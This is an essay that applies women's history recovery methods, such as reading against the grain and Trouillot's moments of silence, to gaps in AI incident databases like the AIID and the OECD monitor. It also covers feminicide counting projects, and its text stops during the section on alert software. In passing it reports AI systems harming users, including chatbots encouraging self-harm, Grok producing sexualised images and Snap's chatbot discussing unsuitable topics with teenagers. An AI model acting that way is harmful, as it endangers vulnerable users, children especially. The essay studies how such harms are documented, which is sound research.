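# Finding harms that were never recorded: what the methods of women's history suggest for AI incident databases

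## Why some lives and some harms never enter the record

Archival silence is the absence of a person or event from surviving records. It can happen because nobody wrote anything down, or because nobody kept, catalogued or used what was written. Historians of women have worked on the problem since the 1960s, and their techniques for reconstructing the lives of people missing from official records are called recovery methods.

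People who track AI harms seem to face a similar gap. An AI incident is an event in which someone alleges or finds that an AI system contributed to harm or near harm. Public databases collect these incidents, mostly from news reports. Two of the best known are the AI Incident Database (AIID) and the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. A harm that no journalist covers will probably be missing from both. The historians' methods might help to find such harms, but this idea still needs testing and has no established school of thought behind it.

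Jane Franklin Mecom, who died in 1794, was Benjamin Franklin's youngest sister. The two wrote to each other for 63 years, but her letters from the first 30 years are lost, as her biographer Jill Lepore told The Diane Rehm Show (2013). She had 12 children and buried 11, according to the Harvard Gazette's *The tale of Benny and Jenny* (2012). The Harvard Gazette's *On closer inspection, not such a plain Jane* reports that no picture of her exists and that, apart from her letters, her only account of her life is a 16-page booklet listing births and deaths.

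An unrecorded AI harm is harder to illustrate, because anyone who can name and date it has already found it. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) uses a hypothetical case instead. A credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country lowers the scores of people who live in certain postcodes. The harm is real but diffuse. None of the people affected can afford to bring a claim, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the system without anyone having identified the pattern.

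Alvi Choudhury's arrest nearly went unrecorded as an AI harm. Police face recognition software wrongly matched him to a wanted man, and officers held him for almost ten hours. His solicitor recounts that he assumed an officer had seen a brown man with curly hair and decided to arrest him (Gould (2026), in *How My Client Alvi Choudhury Was Wrongfully Arrested*). If he had kept believing this, he might have complained about prejudice, and nobody would have filed the case under AI. Such a complaint would have had some basis, because the officers who reviewed the match apparently saw little beyond a broad racial resemblance.

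### How women's history took shape

Women's history became a field of its own in the United States in the late 1960s and 1970s. Gerda Lerner, one of its founders, published her first essay on how to write it in 1969, shortly before activists in the new women's movement also began calling for a history of women. Moseley (1980), in *Sources for the New Women's History*, attributes the field's rise to that movement, to the growth of social history (the study of ordinary people's lives), and to the exhaustion of an older women's history that had looked mainly for great women to set beside great men. The books came a little later, and a selective count in the American Historical Association's *Priorities and Challenges in Women's History Research* includes 10 titles on American women for 1970–75 and 36 for 1975–80.

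Much of the source material for women's history already existed, but archivists had had little reason to look for it. In the later 1970s, a national survey sent field workers into hundreds of American repositories to find records of women, and the guide to what they found filled two volumes. *Lessons from Archives* (Jo and Gebru, 2019) points out that archivists began to document people outside the elite in earnest only with the social history of the 1960s. The paper had already applied archival practice to machine learning, though to collecting training data rather than recording incidents.

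Historians who found more women still had to decide how to write about them. In a 1975 essay reprinted in her collection *The Majority Finds Its Past*, Lerner (1979) sorted the existing work into stages, borrowing the names of the first two from Mari Jo Buhle, Ann Gordon and Nancy Schrom. In compensatory history, historians ask which notable women are missing and what they achieved. Notable women were exceptional, so their lives reveal little about what most women did. In contribution history, the questions are how society oppressed women and what women added to movements that historians already thought important, such as abolition or trade unionism. The movement stays in the foreground, and historians judge the women by their effect on it.

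Lerner thought both stages were necessary but wanted to move beyond them to what she called "new questions to all of history". One such question is whether the usual periods fit women's history. On her reading, women lost status and had fewer occupations open to them during and after the American Revolution, which historians had treated as a turning point for everybody. The historian Richard Vann half seriously proposed that the rubber nipple mattered as much to women as the Bessemer converter, which made steel cheap, did to men.

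Lerner's distinction also applies well to AI. Adding missing incidents to a database one at a time is compensatory work. It is useful, but it keeps the incident as the unit of counting, and the credit-scoring case fits that unit badly because it did not happen on a particular day. A question of Lerner's third kind would be whether incidents are the right thing to count. Mengesha and colleagues partly take up this question, arguing that a raw count of incidents mixes up how readily people report, how widely a system is used and how often it does harm. They instead propose questions of a fixed form: among these people or conversations, exposed in this way, how many harms occurred in a year?

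### Reading against the grain

When the people a historian studies left no papers, she has to use papers that others wrote for other purposes. Reading these papers against the grain means using them to learn about people or matters their authors did not mean to describe. Nupur Chaudhuri, who co-edited the essay collection *Contesting Archives*, told Inside Higher Ed that when she began her research she could find hardly any primary sources on women who were not famous; archivists had filed most married women's papers under their husbands or fathers. Chaudhuri reads against the grain by asking of any document who is speaking for whom. Her co-editor Mary Elizabeth Perry puts more weight on the writer's power and motives, and on what the writer left out.

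Historians use the term "incidental evidence" for information that a source gives while recording something else. One example is in the letters between Benjamin Franklin and his sister Jane. In the 1740s Jane was angry that her son, a printer's apprentice in New York, had caught smallpox and, she believed, had received poor care. Benjamin, trying to calm her, wrote back that the Black woman in the printer's house was nursing him well. His reassurance is also a record of an enslaved woman's work, and Lepore said on The Diane Rehm Show that it is the only reference to slavery in the siblings' correspondence.

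This evidence is thin, and a sympathetic reader can easily make too much of it. Perry admits that she would have loved to write about Fatima, an enslaved woman in the Spanish records, as a heroine, but the document showed someone who was mostly a victim. The method has not removed the difficulty, either. Staff at American historic houses were still complaining in 2026 that women appear only in passing or through men's records, according to Engaging Places' *Rethinking How We Find and Interpret Women at Historic Sites*.

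Police paperwork can be read the same way. EPIC, an American privacy organisation, reports that officers often conceal their use of face recognition by writing that they identified a suspect through "investigative means". A defence lawyer who knows this can ask whether the phrase refers to face recognition. The phrase alone doesn't prove that it does, since it could also describe ordinary detective work.

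### Four moments at which silence enters

Michel-Rolph Trouillot, a Haitian-American anthropologist, gave the most widely used account of how such gaps arise. In *Silencing the Past* (1995), he argues that silences enter history at four moments: the making of sources, the making of archives, the making of narratives, and the making of "history in the final instance", when people decide afterwards what mattered. In his view, silences begin with the sources because people note some occurrences and not others, so "the production of traces is always also the creation of silences".

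His own cases were the Haitian Revolution and Columbus, but Jane Franklin's losses sort quite well under the same four heads.

The law made it harder for her to create written sources. When she was a child, the Massachusetts Poor Law required that boys be taught to write, but girls only had to be taught to read. Lepore believes that Benjamin taught her to write, and she struggled with spelling all her life.

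When the British occupied Boston, Jane got her brother's letters out of the city in a trunk, but either he threw away her early letters or, Lepore suggests, one of his biographers did. Some of her belongings survive in museums under his name, because people thought they would be worth more that way.

More was lost when people wrote the narratives. Franklin left her out of his autobiography. Jared Sparks, a president of Harvard, used parts of her letters in a life of Franklin but cut the dirty jokes. Later scholars had the published Franklin papers, in which almost every other letter is addressed to her, and still wrote very little about her. Her house was lost to a later judgment about what mattered. According to the Yale Daily News, the city of Boston tore it down in 1939 because it blocked the view of a monument to Paul Revere, a hero of the Revolution.

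Trouillot warned against taking the scheme too literally. The moments overlap in real time, and he offered them as conceptual tools, not as a description of how anyone writes a particular history. They show that silences differ and so need different remedies, and more data would have helped with few of his examples. In one chapter he recovers a forgotten colonel of the Haitian Revolution, a former slave, by rearranging evidence that was already available. In the next, on why Western historians ignored the revolution as a whole, he presents no new facts. Sources and books on Columbus were plentiful, but the long history of conflict over what he stood for had disappeared from view.

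### Six filters for an AI harm

Mengesha and colleagues describe the way into a public incident database as a funnel with six filters.

The first is detection, which means the harm has to happen and somebody has to be able to notice it. A borrower in the credit-scoring case sees one refusal but can't see the pattern across postcodes. The second is attribution, which means recognising the harm as an AI failure. Choudhury's case nearly failed at this step. Defendants in the United States may never learn enough to attribute a harm to AI, because the country has no set standard on whether police must disclose that they used face recognition.

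The third filter is recording. Someone must create a record, and it must survive. The fourth is disclosure and reporting, where the record must reach a person who will report it. Even when records are abundant, they can go unreported. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, that cannot keep up with the disturbing material in millions of messages.

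Capture, the fifth, means that the database picks up the report. The AI Incident Database credits its lead editor, Daniel Atherton, with 3,336 report contributions and the next named contributor with 417. Atherton's contributions are about 57 per cent of the 5,866 total submissions that Mengesha and colleagues count, so what he reads must shape the collection.

The last factor is scope, or whether the event fits the database's definition. The AIID's definition of an incident includes "near harm", while the AIM has a separate category, the hazard, for events that could plausibly have led to harm. An event that could have caused harm but did not can therefore be an incident in the AIID and a hazard in the AIM.

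Some harms pass all six easily, as when an American chatbot gives a shocking answer in English, the answer goes viral and the company apologises. Cases of algorithmic bias that surface through lawsuits have a moderate chance of passing. Slow, diffuse harms to poor or remote populations have a low chance, particularly where nobody regulates the field and the people who know about the harm have reasons to keep quiet.

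An incident can also be recorded without most of the harm it caused. The ACLU of Georgia's *More Than a Dozen Wrongful Arrests* describes a Ms. Williams, whom police wrongly arrested after relying on face recognition. They released her in December, halfway across the country from her home, with no phone and no money. She lost her job, and five years later she was still trying to recover. An entry that counted only one wrongful arrest would be correct but would leave out most of what happened to her.

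### Where the two schemes part company

Set side by side, the filters and the moments match in the middle and come apart at both ends.

| Filter for an AI harm | Nearest of Trouillot's moments | How good the match is |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Making of sources | Partial: the difficulty begins before there is anything to write down |
| Attribution | None | No clean counterpart |
| Recording | Making of sources and of archives | Good, though one filter covers both creation and survival |
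| Disclosure and reporting | Making of archives | Partial: papers can reach an archive without anyone choosing to report their contents |
| Capture | Making of archives | Close: editors collect, as archivists do |
| Scope | Making of archives; final significance | Partial: a definition settles in advance what matters |
| None | Making of narratives | The funnel ends once the event is in the database |

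Attribution is the most serious mismatch. A historian can usually tell when a court roll or household account mentions a woman, but a person harmed by software may not know that software was involved, even if they know everything else about the harm and have it in writing. The nearest parallel is Jane Franklin's misfiled belongings, where the record also survives under the wrong heading. But a curator can correct a label once she learns who owned the object, whereas attributing a harm to an AI system requires someone to establish what caused it.

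The filters also don't always apply in the fixed order that a funnel suggests. Choudhury was in police custody before he knew about the software, so recording probably came before attribution. This order makes recovery easier, because a later investigator can add a missing cause to an existing record but has nothing to work from if nobody made one.

The funnel ends once a harm is recorded, but half of Trouillot's scheme covers what happens afterward. He would also count it as silence if a harm stayed in a database for years without anyone citing it or acting on it, much as Jane Franklin was overlooked in her brother's published papers.

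### How the losses multiply

Mengesha and colleagues note that the biases at the various stages compound multiplicatively. Let p₁ be the share of harms that pass detection, p₂ the share of those that also pass attribution, and so on. The share that reaches the database is then

p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅ × p₆.

Nobody knows the real values, so these figures are invented for illustration. If 6,400 harms occur and each filter passes half of what reaches it, detection leaves 3,200, attribution 1,600, recording 800, disclosure 400, capture 200 and scope 100. Only about 1.6 per cent of the harms remain, even though no single filter removes more than half of what reaches it.

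The filters change the mix of recorded harms as well as the total. If a second group of 6,400 harms were all dramatic and public, and every filter passed 90 per cent of them, about 3,400 would reach the database. It would then contain about 34 dramatic harms for every one of the other kind, even though the two kinds were equally common.

Better collecting would help less than its advocates might hope. If the editors in the first example captured every report they received, the number of entries would rise from 100 to 200. The other 6,200 harms would still be missing, 6,000 of them because the editors never received a report.

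## Incident databases built from news reports

The AIID and the AIM probably draw on much the same news stories, but their results look very different. The AIID relies mostly on people, while the AIM relies almost entirely on software.

### From a web form to a numbered incident

An AIID entry begins when somebody submits a report, usually a news article, through a public web form. Contributors also send academic papers, legal filings and social media posts. Mengesha and colleagues learned from correspondence with contributors that most of them simply send in articles about incidents they happen to read about. Some also set up keyword alerts, or use language models and Google Translate to follow the press in other languages.

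Editors then review the submission and decide whether it describes an incident. A new event gets its own number, and later reports about it go under that number. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) analysed the database as it stood in March 2025, when it held 962 incidents and 4,743 reports, with between 1 and 58 reports per incident. They advise against treating the number of reports as a measure of how much attention an incident got, because a single prolific submitter has often supplied most of them. One such submitter told the researchers that the search for more articles ended when new ones added nothing interesting or time ran out.

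When Mengesha and colleagues counted in 2026, the AI Incident Database (AIID) had 1,460 incidents. Of its 5,866 submissions, 4,932 came from 123 named contributors and 934 from anonymous ones. Atherton made so many of the submissions that the effective number of contributors is much smaller than 123. The database has kept growing. Its front page showed incident 1697 on 21 September 2026, and its list of cases involving large language model developers has since included incident 1783.

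### Sorting the news by software

The AIM collects incidents from news reports, not from submissions. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the process used since November 2024. Event Registry, a news service, processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into an "event". The AIM then retrieves the events with AI-related tags, such as "facial recognition" or "self-driving car", which number about 1,000 a day.

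A small language model reads the summary of each event and discards those that seem unrelated to harm. A larger model then sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The models next classify the individual articles, and the event takes the most common label. If an event looked like an incident from its summary but two of its three articles describe a hazard, it is relabelled as a hazard. If no article qualifies, the event is dropped.

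Another model writes the title, summary and other details, such as the type of harm and the country. It works from three articles, which the system chooses by how highly each outlet ranks in its own country. Finally, the software finds the ten existing entries whose summaries are closest in meaning to the new one, and a model checks whether the event belongs with any of them. If it doesn't, the AIM creates a new entry.

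The process runs daily and adds articles to an event for four days. This captures the peak of the coverage, but the OECD acknowledges that later articles are likely to end up as separate events. Coverage of a serious harm can go on for years, through an arrest, a lawsuit and a settlement. One entry in the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, dated 2 December 2026, concerns the $1.5 billion settlement that the AI company Anthropic agreed to in 2025 over its use of pirated books. The new information seems to have been that a Croatian novelist's work was among the books.

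Mengesha and colleagues counted 14,530 entries in the AIM, of which 9,218 were incidents and 5,312 were hazards. The total was about 18,100 in early October 2026, according to the OECD, and about 19,565 in early December. Between those two dates, it grew by roughly 25 entries a day.

More than a third of the entries in the 2026 count were hazards, which is a loose category. In the first two days of December the AIM logged thwarted cyberattacks on Greek ministries as a hazard. These were near misses in the ordinary sense, because they could have caused harm but did not. The AIM gave the same label to Elon Musk's warnings about human extinction and to a talk in which the Greek prime minister told students to beware of deepfakes (realistic fake video, images or audio). These entries fit the front page's description of the AIM as an "automated media discourse monitor".

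Mengesha and colleagues searched both databases for cases of chatbots encouraging self-harm or failing to discourage it. The AIM returned 77 full matches for 2025, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and articles about a general pattern. The AIID returned 12 matches, six of which concerned individuals. The two searches weren't identical, but the AIM yielded fewer distinct cases despite having roughly ten times as many entries.

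### Deciding what counts as one incident

Human editors avoid many of these duplicates, but they still have to decide where one incident ends and the next begins. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) explains why this is often hard.

One of their examples is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Many children went into foster care, and the government eventually resigned. It isn't clear when the algorithm entered the process, or when the harm to the families could be said to have ended. The editors gave the whole scandal one incident number, though they could have treated each family as a separate incident.

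Repeated harms cause a different difficulty. A translation program can offend thousands of people in the same way, one at a time, and a driver-assistance system can cause a series of similar crashes that press reports don't distinguish. The editors proposed calling such cases "variants" of a known incident if they share its causes, involve the same system and produce similar harm.

Some harms may have no individual victim to name. The AIID has an entry on YouTube's recommendation system, which reportedly showed more videos about election fraud to people who already doubted an election's result. Paeth and colleagues concede that it is unclear whether those viewers were directly harmed. They include such cases because they think polarisation harms society, but admit that these are perhaps the hardest entries to compare with others.

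As a result, incidents that each get one number can differ greatly in kind and scale. In the summer of 2026, the AIID gave one number to Discord's automated moderation system, which had reportedly banned more than 8,000 users by mistake, and another to a delivery robot that hit a bus shelter in Chicago. Both entries are reasonable, but a total that counts them equally is a poor measure of how much harm occurred.

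### Which harms make the news

Mengesha and colleagues think a harm is most likely to get into these databases if it is sudden, dramatic, new and obviously caused by AI. Its chances are also better if the victim is an identifiable person who speaks English, has resources and is willing to complain, or if it involves a regulated industry or a fashionable subject. Slow, diffuse harms that are hard to trace to an AI system, like the one in the credit-scoring case, are less likely to be recorded.

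Most of this follows from what journalists consider news. Richards and colleagues note that the press prefers surprising or controversial incidents, and that people then submit only a small fraction of press reports, almost all of them in English.

The preference for novelty also means that a harm can be too common to record. *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) cites an estimate that Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, produced 6,700 sexualised images an hour after an update in December 2025. Newspapers would not report each image separately, and editors could not give each one its own database entry.

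Even a recorded incident may lack important facts. Booth reports that in more than a third of incidents since 2023, the developer of the AI system was unknown. Atherton attributes this to how journalists cover scams on Facebook: they name its owner, Meta, but rarely find out which tool the scammers used. The attribution filter therefore also affects incidents that reach the database, since readers learn that AI was involved without learning who developed it.

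The language gap is easier to fix. In *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2026) describes how reports of AI-generated videos around an election in Kosovo led him to search back through the local press for incidents that the foreign press had mostly ignored. At least 15 of the 148 incidents that the AIID added between May and July 2026 came from Kosovo.

The field workers of the 1970s did something similar when they searched American repositories for records of women. In both cases the material existed, but somebody had to decide to look for it. Both searches were also limited to what had already been recorded, and Atherton could find only what local journalists had written. Almost all of the Kosovo entries concern fake political images and videos, which are harms that happen in public. A biased credit-scoring model in Kosovo would probably still be missing from the database.

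### Why a rising count is hard to read

Reports of AI incidents in the AIID rose by 50 per cent a year from 2022 to 2024, according to Booth, and by October 2025 the year's total had passed that of 2024. AI systems may have become more harmful over this period, but the count could also have risen for at least three other reasons.

First, people use AI far more than they used to. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that conversations in which American users sought support from chatbots about suicide or self-harm roughly tripled between 2024 and 2025, while harmful responses grew by a factor of about 1.7. If they are right, the average conversation became safer even as the total harm grew. A count of incidents would show only the growth, so data on exposure, the number of conversations in which the harm could have occurred, has to come from another source.

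Journalists have also become more interested in AI, and Atherton told Booth that the rise in incidents partly reflects this scrutiny.

The last reason is the editors' own work. In an earlier *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton counted 108 incidents added to the AIID in the three months to January 2026. The AIID added 148 between May and July, and the search in Kosovo accounts for more than a third of the increase. Some of the new entries also describe old events. One concerns the wrongful arrest of Kimberlee Williams, apparently the Ms. Williams whose case the ACLU of Georgia described. The AIID dates it to June 2021, about five years before the entry was added. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as measures of how often harm occurred.

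In *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism* (2024), Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian point out that the AIID took in fewer reports in 2022 because of a limitation in data collection, not because there were fewer incidents. This could exaggerate any growth measured from 2022. For example, Booth reports that incidents involving malicious use of AI have grown eightfold since then, and part of that growth may come from the unusually low starting point.

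Some analysts use shares of coverage instead of totals. The OECD's working paper *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts the AIM's reports into 14 themes, including synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health. It finds that some themes take up a growing share of the coverage, some take up a shrinking share, and others come and go. Using shares removes the effect of a general rise in coverage and is useful for studying the press.

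Shares can mislead too, because they have to add up to 100 per cent. Suppose that privacy accounts for 100 of 1,000 reports in one year and 150 of 3,000 in the next (the figures are invented). Its share has halved, from 10 to 5 per cent, although reports about it have increased by half. According to the AIM's front page, incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, but this could also mean that other AI news has grown faster. A regulator could easily be wrong to take a declining share as a sign that a problem is going away.

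### Children in the record

*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) shows what researchers can and can't learn from these databases. It analyses 1,331 incidents in which AI harmed somebody under 18 or plausibly could have. Of these, 1,143 came from the AIM, 47 from the AIID and 141 from the AIAAIC, a third public collection, which covers controversies over algorithms and automation as well as AI.

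Each incident had to involve AI materially, affect at least one minor and come with enough detail to classify. Two researchers independently recorded the harm to the child, any wider harm to society and the failure most directly involved, then settled disagreements by discussion.

They measured their agreement on a random sample of 150 incidents, using a scale on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement was 0.73 for the type of harm and 0.67 for the type of failure. The usual threshold for firm conclusions is 0.80, so they call their findings about failures provisional.

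The largest group of harms, with 475 incidents, concerned children's dignity and how AI depicted them. Psychological harms came next, with 409. Sexualisation and sexual exploitation together accounted for 447 incidents, about a third of the total. In one case, students at a school in Almendralejo, Spain, used an app to turn ordinary photographs of their female classmates into fake nudes. The girls had never used the app, so safeguards designed to protect its users could not have protected them.

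The researchers traced 779 incidents mainly to how people and organisations deployed a system, and only 196 to the behaviour of the model. They conclude that testing models before release cannot by itself reveal most of the harms to children that the press documents.

That is plausible, but news reports would probably show more deployment failures even if faulty models were more common. A journalist can discover that an app had no proper age check, but usually can't examine the model behind it. The categories are also hard to separate. Snap put a chatbot into an app popular with teenagers, and the chatbot discussed unsuitable topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds. The researchers classed this as a failure of deployment, but someone else might have blamed the model.

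Jiao and colleagues caution that sexualisation ranks first among the harms the public hears about, but that this doesn't make it more common than emotional dependency, which builds up in private and rarely produces an event to report. Their coding scheme included desensitisation as a type of psychological harm, but they placed no incidents in that category. The coders may have preferred neighbouring categories, but it is at least as likely that journalists don't report on a child who gradually stops being shocked by violent material.

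They also state that no child's own account of harm appears in the 1,331 incidents. Every case reached them through a journalist, a litigant, a regulator or a platform. Chaudhuri asks who is speaking for whom, and in these cases someone else is always speaking for the child.

A child's words can still reach the database through news reports. Richards and colleagues describe the AIID's entry on a high school in Westfield, New Jersey, where fake nude images of female students reportedly circulated in 2023. A 14-year-old who said she was among more than 30 victims started a website and a charity, and she and her mother went to Washington to lobby for new laws. Journalists quoted their frustration at the lack of legal protection. She is in the record because she campaigned in public, while the other girls appear mainly in the count of victims.

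### What press reports can still teach

The AIID's founders took aviation as their model. Specialist investigators publish detailed findings about air accidents, and the whole industry learns from them. News reports about AI rarely contain that kind of technical detail, and critics have argued that developers can learn little from them.

Richards and colleagues accept this criticism and use the same documents to study what people did after the harm became known. This only loosely resembles reading against the grain, because journalists intend to report how companies and victims react.

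The AIID's editors had begun to tag reports that contained an official response from a developer or the organisation using the system. By March 2025 they had tagged 163 reports across 48 incidents. Richards and colleagues found that only five of the 163 were official and proactive responses. The rest were mainly comments companies gave when asked, or reactions from parents, victims and legislators.

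Their most surprising finding is that incidents with a known culprit don't seem more likely to get a response. Incidents in which the same organisation built and ran the system made up about 45 per cent of the database but only 33 per cent of the incidents with responses. Those in which both developer and user were unknown made up 9.4 per cent of the database and 29 per cent of the incidents with responses. Most of these were deepfake cases like Westfield, where parents organised, the police opened an investigation and members of Congress reintroduced a bill.

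The finding is weaker than it looks because the figures show public outcry rather than accountability. Twenty-nine per cent of 48 is about 14 incidents, and in those cases the response cannot have come from the party responsible, because nobody knew who that was.

Richards and colleagues also look for cases where they would expect a public argument and find none. They found only one response to the incidents in which governments had harmed the public with systems from known developers, even though these included wrongful arrests. That response concerned changes to how the Detroit police use face recognition, after three false arrests and a successful lawsuit. Trouillot would recognise this kind of silence, in which the event is in the archive but gets little attention. But a missing response in the AIID could also mean that nobody submitted the article about it. Anyone using this method would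 have to check the wider press before concluding that an institution had not responded.

Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, apply a similar idea on a larger scale. They used a language model to extract the reported responses from 9,705 entries in the AIID, the AIM and the AIAAIC, and could classify 6,893 of the entries. In more than three quarters of these, they found at least one kind of response, such as a lawsuit, a product restriction or a denial, that an existing list of safety measures had left out. They used one article per entry, so they will have missed much of what happened later, and they note that a reported promise doesn't prove that anyone kept it.

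The editors know about most of these weaknesses and have documented many of them. Atherton told Booth that all the world's reporting covers only "a fraction of the lived realities" of people harmed by AI, but that news remains one of the best public sources. Paeth and colleagues add that even mandatory reporting would leave gaps, because companies may not have kept the relevant information or ever had it.

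It is hard to name a better public source of the same breadth than news reports. Laws in the European Union and California now require some developers to report incidents, but only the most serious ones, and the public may never see the reports. This defence of news reports works less well for harms that stay private. Mengesha and colleagues say that studying these harms requires surveys and data from the companies that run the systems, and that better press coverage would not be a substitute.

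## Counting killings of women that official figures miss

Activists who count killings of women also work mostly from the news, but they treat a news report as a lead to follow up. They record feminicide, the killing of women for reasons tied to their gender. Many writers say "femicide", but Latin American feminists introduced "feminicide" to include the state's part in these killings, such as police neglect.

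These activists produce counterdata, which is data that outsiders gather because the responsible institution does not collect or publish it. The practice is older than the term. *News as Data for Activists*, by Bhargava, Suresh and colleagues, cites as an early example *The Red Record*, in which Ida B. Wells published statistics on American lynchings in 1895. Feminicide databases probably come closer than anything else so far to combining feminist recovery work with an incident database.

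Catherine D'Ignazio, who teaches urban science and planning at MIT, wrote *Counting Feminicide* (2024) about the people who count killings of women. She draws on Data Against Feminicide, a project in which researchers and activists study this work and design software for it. The project has catalogued more than 150 such counting efforts. According to Northeastern University, the book divides the work into four stages: resolving to start, researching, recording, and refusing or using the data.

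One of the best-known databases is María Salguero's map of feminicides in Mexico. openDemocracy reports that Salguero, a geophysicist who had already mapped people who had disappeared, began it in her spare time in 2016. According to *Data Justice Stories* (2022), she collects press reports of killings every day and uses a United Nations tool to judge whether gender played a part. Each entry gives details such as the killer's relationship to the victim and the type of feminicide, and readers can filter the map by age, place and whether she has verified the case.

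### From a search query to a name

For *Feminicide and counterdata production* (2022), D'Ignazio, Cruxên and colleagues interviewed 15 people from ten projects in six countries. Seven of the projects relied mainly on news reports, and all ten searched the web for new cases.

Helena Suárez Val, one of the researchers, runs the database Feminicidio Uruguay. She searches for cases by combining words for violent death with words for women. Her list includes "prostitute" and "man dressed as a woman" because some journalists describe victims that way. She may have to search for an insulting phrase to find the killing of a trans woman. This is close to reading against the grain, since she uses a reporter's prejudiced wording to find someone the reporter misdescribed.

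Search engines miss many cases, so activists also look elsewhere. The Brazilian project Uma por Uma kept a list of blogs from rural areas. Carmen Castello, who tracks cases in Puerto Rico, gave up automated alerts and went back to local newspapers and television news. Families come forward too. Annita Lucchesi of the Sovereign Bodies Institute, which records missing and murdered Indigenous women, remembered a daughter who cried at the prospect of seeing her mother in the database, because her mother had always felt that she didn't matter.

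Verifying a case can take months. Uma por Uma warns that the first reports contain many errors, and most projects keep a list of articles on hold until they learn more. Suárez Val and Uma por Uma also follow women whose partners have seriously injured them, and add them to their records if they die. The AIM, by comparison, stops adding articles to an event after four days.

The activists then classify the killing, often differently from the police. Many laws on feminicide cover little beyond killings by a partner, and Uma por Uma documented dozens more gender-related killings than the Brazilian authorities recognised. Some projects only mark whether a case is feminicide. Others have separate categories for the killing of a sex worker, of a trans woman, or of somebody a woman loved, committed to hurt her. D'Ignazio says in MIT News' *3 Questions* that no single law or activist definition is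 definitive. That seems fair, but differing definitions make it hard to combine totals from different projects.

The people who keep these counts then add details about each victim. Dawn Wilcox, a school nurse in Texas who runs Women Count USA, spends many hours looking for photographs of victims, partly because the press often prints a picture of the murder scene. She used to record how many children each woman had, but dropped the category because she thought the women mattered for their own sake. Lucchesi's institute added a field for murders within 50 miles of an extractive industry, such as mining, because Indigenous communities had linked these industries to sexual violence. In Lerner's terms this was a new question, and it took a lot of work to answer, because the institute has to go back through about 4,000 existing cases for every new field.

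Publication is the last step, and activists sometimes decide against it. Cuántas Más, a Bolivian project, took its map offline because it feared the map would stigmatise certain regions. The Sovereign Bodies Institute has turned down several requests from police in the United States and Canada for its data. Suárez Val has deleted social media posts about a woman when her relatives asked. In a review of D'Ignazio's book, Yuce (2026) observes that refusals like these fit badly with laws and policies that depend on documentation. A group that wants the state to act on its figures may also have good reasons to withhold them.

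### What the Mexican totals count

Salguero told El Universal that she had registered about 2,400 murders of women in 2016, the same number in 2017 and more than 2,500 in 2018. The official figure for 2018 was 891 alleged feminicides. The two figures count different things, so the gap between them does not show that the Mexican state overlooked almost two thirds of the deaths.

The official figures come from state prosecutors, who decide which killings to classify as feminicide and record the others as ordinary homicides. For 2020, Megalópolis MX reports an official total of 3,723 intentional killings of women, with 940 classified as feminicide and 2,783 as homicide. Most of the deaths left out of the feminicide figure were already in the official records under another heading.

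Salguero's figure for 2019 may well be an official total rather than a count from her map. El Universal reports her statement that 3,825 women were murdered that year, beside an official count of 976 feminicides. If 3,825 came from her map, it would mean a rise of about 50 per cent in one year, but in the same article she warns of a 6 per cent rise in murders of women. The figure is also close to the official total of about 3,800 intentional killings implied by the changes from 2019 that Megalópolis MX reports.

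If the 6 per cent is right, the figures for 2018 look like this:

| Count for Mexico, 2018 | Number | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Official feminicides | 891 | Killings that prosecutors classified as feminicide |
| Salguero's map | Just over 2,500 | Killings of women that she registered, mainly from the press |
| All murders of women | About 3,600 | An estimate: 3,825 divided by 1.06 |

On this estimate, one person reading the news in her spare time recorded nearly three times as many killings as the official feminicide figure, but about 1,100 fewer than the total. The authorities probably knew of more deaths than she did, so the map's main value is in the information it adds about each death.

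Feminicides made up about a quarter of the killings of women in Mexico in 2023 in both official and independent counts. *Public perceptions of feminicide and the feminist movement in Mexico* cites a citizen observatory's figures, in which the authorities classified 827 of 3,408 murders of women as feminicide, or 24 per cent. The organisation Data Cívica used its own method and found 1.38 feminicides per 100,000 women, against 5.5 homicides of women overall, or 25 per cent. This agreement is a reason not to treat every murder outside the official figure as a hidden feminicide, though it doesn't show that prosecutors choose the right cases.

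According to *Understudied and underaddressed*, UN agencies found that 4 in 10 killings of women worldwide lack the context, such as the killer's relationship to the victim, needed to tell whether they were gender-related. Similarly, AI harms can fail to pass the attribution filter because too little is known to link them to an AI system.

### Software to find the articles

Reading about killings every day is slow and distressing, so Data Against Feminicide built two tools with the activists. One is a browser extension that highlights names, places, ages and dates in an article. The other sends email alerts about articles that probably describe a feminicide.

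For the alerts, each group writes a search query and chooses its region. The software collects matching stories from several news services, and a classifier scores each one. The software keeps stories that score above a threshold, normally 0.75, groups those that seem to describe the same event, and emails the list. The first English classifier was a logistic regression, a simple statistical method that estimates a probability from a story's words. The researchers trained it on about 400 hand-labelled articles.

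*Participatory Machine Learning Models in Feminicide News Alert Detection* (Dogan, 2022) reports a model's results on 74 articles not used in training. The model identified 93 per cent of the articles about feminicide and classified 81 per cent of all the articles correctly. It made about 14 errors, of which at most five can have been missed articles about feminicide. Most of the errors were therefore false alarms, which are preferable to misses in a tool whose users check every result.

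Seven groups then tried the tools for eight weeks in spring 2021. Those tracking all feminicides in a region found several cases a week through the alerts, including some they would otherwise have missed. The tools worked much less well for the three American groups that tracked killings of Black or Indigenous women. These groups found no cases in some weeks, or lost time to irrelevant alerts.

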